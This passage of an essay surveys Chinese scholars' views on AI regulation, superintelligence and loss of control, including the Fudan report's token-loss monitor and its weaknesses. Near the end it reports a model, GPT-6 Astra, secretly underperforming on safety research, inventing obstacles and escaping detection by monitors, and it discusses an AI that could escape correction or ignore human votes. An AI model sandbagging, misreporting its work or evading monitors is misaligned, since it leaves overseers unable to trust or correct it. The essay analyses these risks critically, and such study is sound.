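Someone also has to pass lessons from one company to the others. The China Society for Science and Technology Ethics plans to identify recurring problems in research and innovation and use them to advise on norms, standards and laws, according to Gao Yali's *中国科技伦理学会成立 梅宏院士担任首任理事长* (2026). This work could become the monitoring and revision stage of the cycle. However, the society is an academic body under the China Association for Science and Technology, so it can recommend changes but cannot make companies adopt them.

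Public literacy, the fourth proposal, still needs much improvement. Wang Shuo reports that Chinese internet users often cite Hollywood films as evidence when they discuss technology ethics. Leng suggests better questions for universities to ask about AI study companions: who decides the default settings, who may stop a system when a risk appears, and who corrects a wrong warning about a student's progress. A user of the companion chatbot could ask who decided that it should message first. Knowing the answer will not help a lonely user much, so literacy is better at producing informed critics than at protecting each user.

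The last proposal, proportionality, limits what the company may do for a given purpose. The chatbot needs some memory of earlier conversations to be a companion, but it does not need the user's location or contact list. Chinese review already requires weighing benefits and risks, and proportionality adds the question of whether a less intrusive design would serve the same purpose.

*中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, criticises calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation that treat AI as one uniform thing. It argues that rules should fit a technology's stage of development, its abilities and its setting. If 20,000 of a chatbot's million users use it heavily, for example, and a reminder is enough for most of those 20,000, a two-hour daily limit on every user would be hard to justify.

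## Why does Duan doubt the story of superintelligence?

Duan's thresholds for a technology depend on somebody being able to stop it after it crosses one. That might not be possible with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all intellectual tasks. Duan's published doubts are much narrower than those of scholars who dismiss the whole subject as a story. In 2024 he objected to fear dominating the discussion of advanced AI, but he also wrote that year that general AI was getting closer and could bring unprecedented risks.

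Some people who doubt superintelligence think it is impossible or far away, and others think the concept is confused. A third group thinks companies profit from the story while it draws attention away from present harms. It matters which of these claims Duan makes, because evidence against one may not affect the other two.

### Duan's statements on general AI

In 2017, Duan published an article on AI's future with "crisis of control" in its title (《控制的危机与人工智能的未来情境》). His clearest statements came in 2024, after chatbots had spread.

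The first is in *生成式人工智能时代的终身创造力培养*, a paper on creativity that Duan and Yu Meng (2024) submitted that March. It describes generative AI as an intelligence parallel to human intelligence. A chess player may move a knight to open up lines for it, while a program makes the same move because it raises the probability of winning. Duan and Yu therefore set aside the question of whether AI "really" has intelligence and ask what kind it has.

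Duan and Yu use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring within a style, and transforming the rules of the style. They argue that language models have partly overcome the lack of world knowledge that held computers back at combining ideas. Whether a model can make and change rules remains an open question. Duan and Yu call this the critical point for an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could improve itself ever faster, and they write that it raises the potential risk to an unprecedented level.

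Duan doesn't claim that superintelligence is impossible. He and Yu expect AI to need human guidance in its creative work for a long time, and they compare it to a baby in swaddling clothes that will eventually grow up. They think that after more rounds of development, once people have screened out the possible ethical risks, it would not be difficult to let AI create on its own.

In *走向通用人工智能之路与人类智能的可塑性重建* (September 2024), Duan described artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with roughly human breadth of ability, as a goal that people can steadily approach. He argued that humanistic reflection should explore how to make human intelligence more plastic, meaning more capable of being reshaped, rather than dwell on whether AI will harm people or imprison human nature. This criticism of emphasis is the closest he comes to criticising the superintelligence story, and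 it fits his view that perceptions of risk shape the space for innovation.

Duan doesn't call the concept of superintelligence confused. His earlier work on data power would support a criticism about who profits, but he and Yu don't apply it to superintelligence. They come closest to that criticism when they say that cultivating human creativity is a social choice that people should not leave to technology.

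### Zhao Tingyang, Zeng Yi and Yang Qingfeng

Zhao Tingyang, another philosopher at CASS, takes the danger more seriously. In a 2018 essay he distinguished near-term worries, such as lost jobs, from the long-term worry that an AI able to reflect on its own rules could escape human control. He imagined a "Gödel bomb", a self-destruct program that would go off if the AI tried to delete it.

Zhao and Duan both see the ability to change rules as a turning point. Zhao makes it the centre of the problem, while Duan and Yu mention it and return to education. Returning to education is reasonable in a paper on creativity, but they don't say how to deal with the danger they have just described. People with more flexible minds may work better with AI, but that flexibility does little to stop a system that people can no longer correct.

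Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, notes in *超级智能灾难性风险及多元应对* (2025) that the Gödel bomb's proposer has abandoned the idea. Yang suggests that a superintelligence should treat humans as ends. If they ordered it to shut down, it would do so without trying to dissuade them or copying itself to survive. This describes a safe superintelligence well, but engineers would still need a way to build one.

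Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, favors slowing the development of superintelligence. He discussed its impact with a People's Daily commentator in an interview that China Daily published as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". The background was an open statement of October 2025 that called for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence. The statement had more than 130,000 signatures by early February 2026, according to Yang and colleagues.

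The general case for delaying superintelligence is that an unnecessary pause would only postpone its benefits, whereas building it when it is unsafe might leave nobody a chance to try again. Duan's proposal for ethical boundaries on scientific inquiry could accommodate such a pause, but it does not commit him to supporting one.

Yang thinks critics of the story overlook its philosophical importance. In *ASI* (2025), known as the "minority report", Yang and other scholars divided opinion on superintelligence into realism and anti-realism, and argued that superintelligence was no longer just imaginary and was becoming a pressing problem. In *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* (2026), Yang discussed scholars who regard superintelligence as new rhetoric or a form of entertainment. He grants that they have noticed real harms in the way industry promotes superintelligence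 through the media. But he thinks dwelling on these harms leads the discussion astray, because it ignores what superintelligence would mean for human existence.

Yang's abstract does not name these scholars, but they may include Liu Yongmou of Renmin University. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, Liu (2024) criticises publicity that oversells AGI and complains that technical writers have no consistent definition or measure of it. However, Liu co-published the minority report, so he hardly dismisses superintelligence as mere talk. Duan is even less likely to be one of Yang's targets, since he calls AGI an enormous challenge and writes about its philosophical meaning himself.

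### What the Fudan report argues

Yang also led the 2026 Fudan report that Duan advised on. Yang and colleagues separate the risks of using a technology, such as misinformation and misuse, from "ontological" risks, which change the way people exist. They think most work on AI risk misses the second kind because it assumes that AI develops continuously from narrow to general to superintelligent, that AI's abilities and risks come in neat levels, and that AI is a tool.

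Yang (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, rejects the idea that AI develops continuously and compares its history to a rock that has cracked but not yet split apart. Duan would probably agree that AI is more than a tool, since he and Yu describe generative AI as a creative agent with some independence. But a goal that people can steadily approach sounds like the continuous development that Yang rejects.

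The main case in the Fudan report is the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American. According to Yang and colleagues, he became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself two months later, and his father then sued Google. They interpret the case through the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who holds that people become who they are inside shared spaces, the smallest of which is the "bubble" between two close people. A chatbot can take the other person's place in the bubble but cannot bear that person's responsibility. Yang and colleagues call the dangers that arise inside such spaces "spherical risk".

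The case only weakly supports their argument about superintelligence, because Gemini was an ordinary commercial product in 2025. If it could do this kind of harm, ontological risk can arise without superintelligence, and it becomes more urgent to examine present systems, as Duan's work on data power encourages.

Yang and colleagues' remedy is an "intelligent contract" between people and machines. A monitoring program compares the AI with a reference model as each piece of text, or token, comes in. For token *t*, the loss *ℓₜ* is high if the AI gave that token a low probability, and *ℓ\*ₜ* is the loss of the reference model. The program adds up the differences:

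*F* = Σ (*ℓₜ* − *ℓ\*ₜ*)

If *F* exceeds a threshold *τ*, the AI stops and a second program looks for a conflict between its rules. *F* measures poor prediction, though Yang and colleagues treat it as a measure of moral "friction". In their sample code *τ* is 0.5. If the AI does worse than the reference by 0.1 on every token, *F* passes the threshold at the sixth token, whether or not the text raises a moral question. The reference is supposed to have the lowest achievable loss, so *F* can only rise as the text gets longer. But a cruel request in familiar words might raise it very little.

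The second program uses a logic with four values: true, false, both and neither. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so an AI given two incompatible orders could derive any action. Marking the conflict as "both" prevents this. In Yang and colleagues' example, the AI must enter a home to save someone's life and must stay out to protect privacy. It suspends the decision, and a small language model writes an explanation for a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. The logic is sound, but the person could die while the AI waits for the committee to meet.

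They want the committee to leave final decisions to humans. Yet when the parties revise the contract itself, a superintelligence would have the same vote as a person who refuses all AI enhancement. They argue that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which people, as the weaker side, could not enforce. But equal votes do not make people any stronger, and a superintelligence that lost a vote could ignore the result just as easily.

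Duan advised on the report, but this does not show that Duan accepts any of these claims. Yang and colleagues cite another adviser, the legal scholar Zhang Ping, on legislation and liability, but Duan appears only in the list of advisers and the biographies. An adviser can also object to a draft and be overruled.

### Testing the doubts against 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proposed in 1859 and proved with AI in November 2026. Anyone who expected such work to remain beyond AI for decades was wrong, and a forecast that advanced AI is far away is now much harder to defend.

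The proof also counts against Duan and Yu's description of generative AI's creativity as essentially the average creativity of humanity, appearing for the first time. A proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years is far above average. Another of their explanations fits the proof better. They wrote that a result that is probable for a system trained on nearly all available data can still be improbable, and so highly creative, for people who each know only a small part of that data.

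Their prediction that AI would need human guidance for a long time is harder to judge. A person posed this problem, and generations of mathematicians had agreed that it was worth solving, so the proof does not show that AI can choose its own goals well. Excelling at mathematics is also not the same as outperforming people at almost all intellectual tasks. Still, the result makes it much harder to assume that people will remain necessary for long.

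The complaint about confused concepts is partly right, and the Fudan report supports it. Yang and colleagues sometimes define superintelligence as AI that clearly surpasses humans in key abilities, but elsewhere they describe it as having self-awareness and first-person experience. The proof is evidence of progress towards superintelligence in the first sense, but almost none in the second. Writers can fix this by stating which sense they mean. But a system does not need to fit either definition to be dangerous.

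Evidence from a working model now challenges the claim that loss of control is only a story. OpenAI's "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was framed as capabilities research and about 10 per cent when it was framed as safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

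OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, and said that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. But the model did not refuse openly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect what it was doing. This is a small but real loss of control, though far from a machine takeover, because a developer who relied on those monitors would usually not have known that the model was holding back.

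The finding is a problem for Duan and Yu, who expected autonomy to be fairly easy once people had screened out the ethical risks. A model's ethical doubts accompanied the hidden behaviour, so giving a system moral scruples may not make it more obedient or more open. The finding is at least as big a problem for the Fudan report, whose contract depends on machines stopping and reporting their moral conflicts to a committee. Yang and colleagues want their monitoring to catch at least 90 per cent of such conflicts, but checking this would require counting the ones it missed.

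Neither the proof nor OpenAI's experiment answers the criticism that companies gain from the story of superintelligence, because neither changes their incentives. A company can attract investors by promising superintelligence, and can make its product look more powerful by warning about it. Liu observes that exaggerated publicity has helped the AI industry grow as well as causing problems. Better results may even make the publicity more effective.

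But a story can be true even if the people telling it have a motive. OpenAI had an interest in presenting its models as capable, and it still published a finding that made one of them look less trustworthy. People can have motives for dismissing the danger too, since a developer that wants fewer rules benefits if officials treat loss of control as science fiction. Duan prefers discussing human abilities to fearing AI, which is reasonable advice for philosophers with limited time, many of whom know more about education than about monitoring models. But it would be risky for a government to follow that advice, because somebody has to check what the models are doing.
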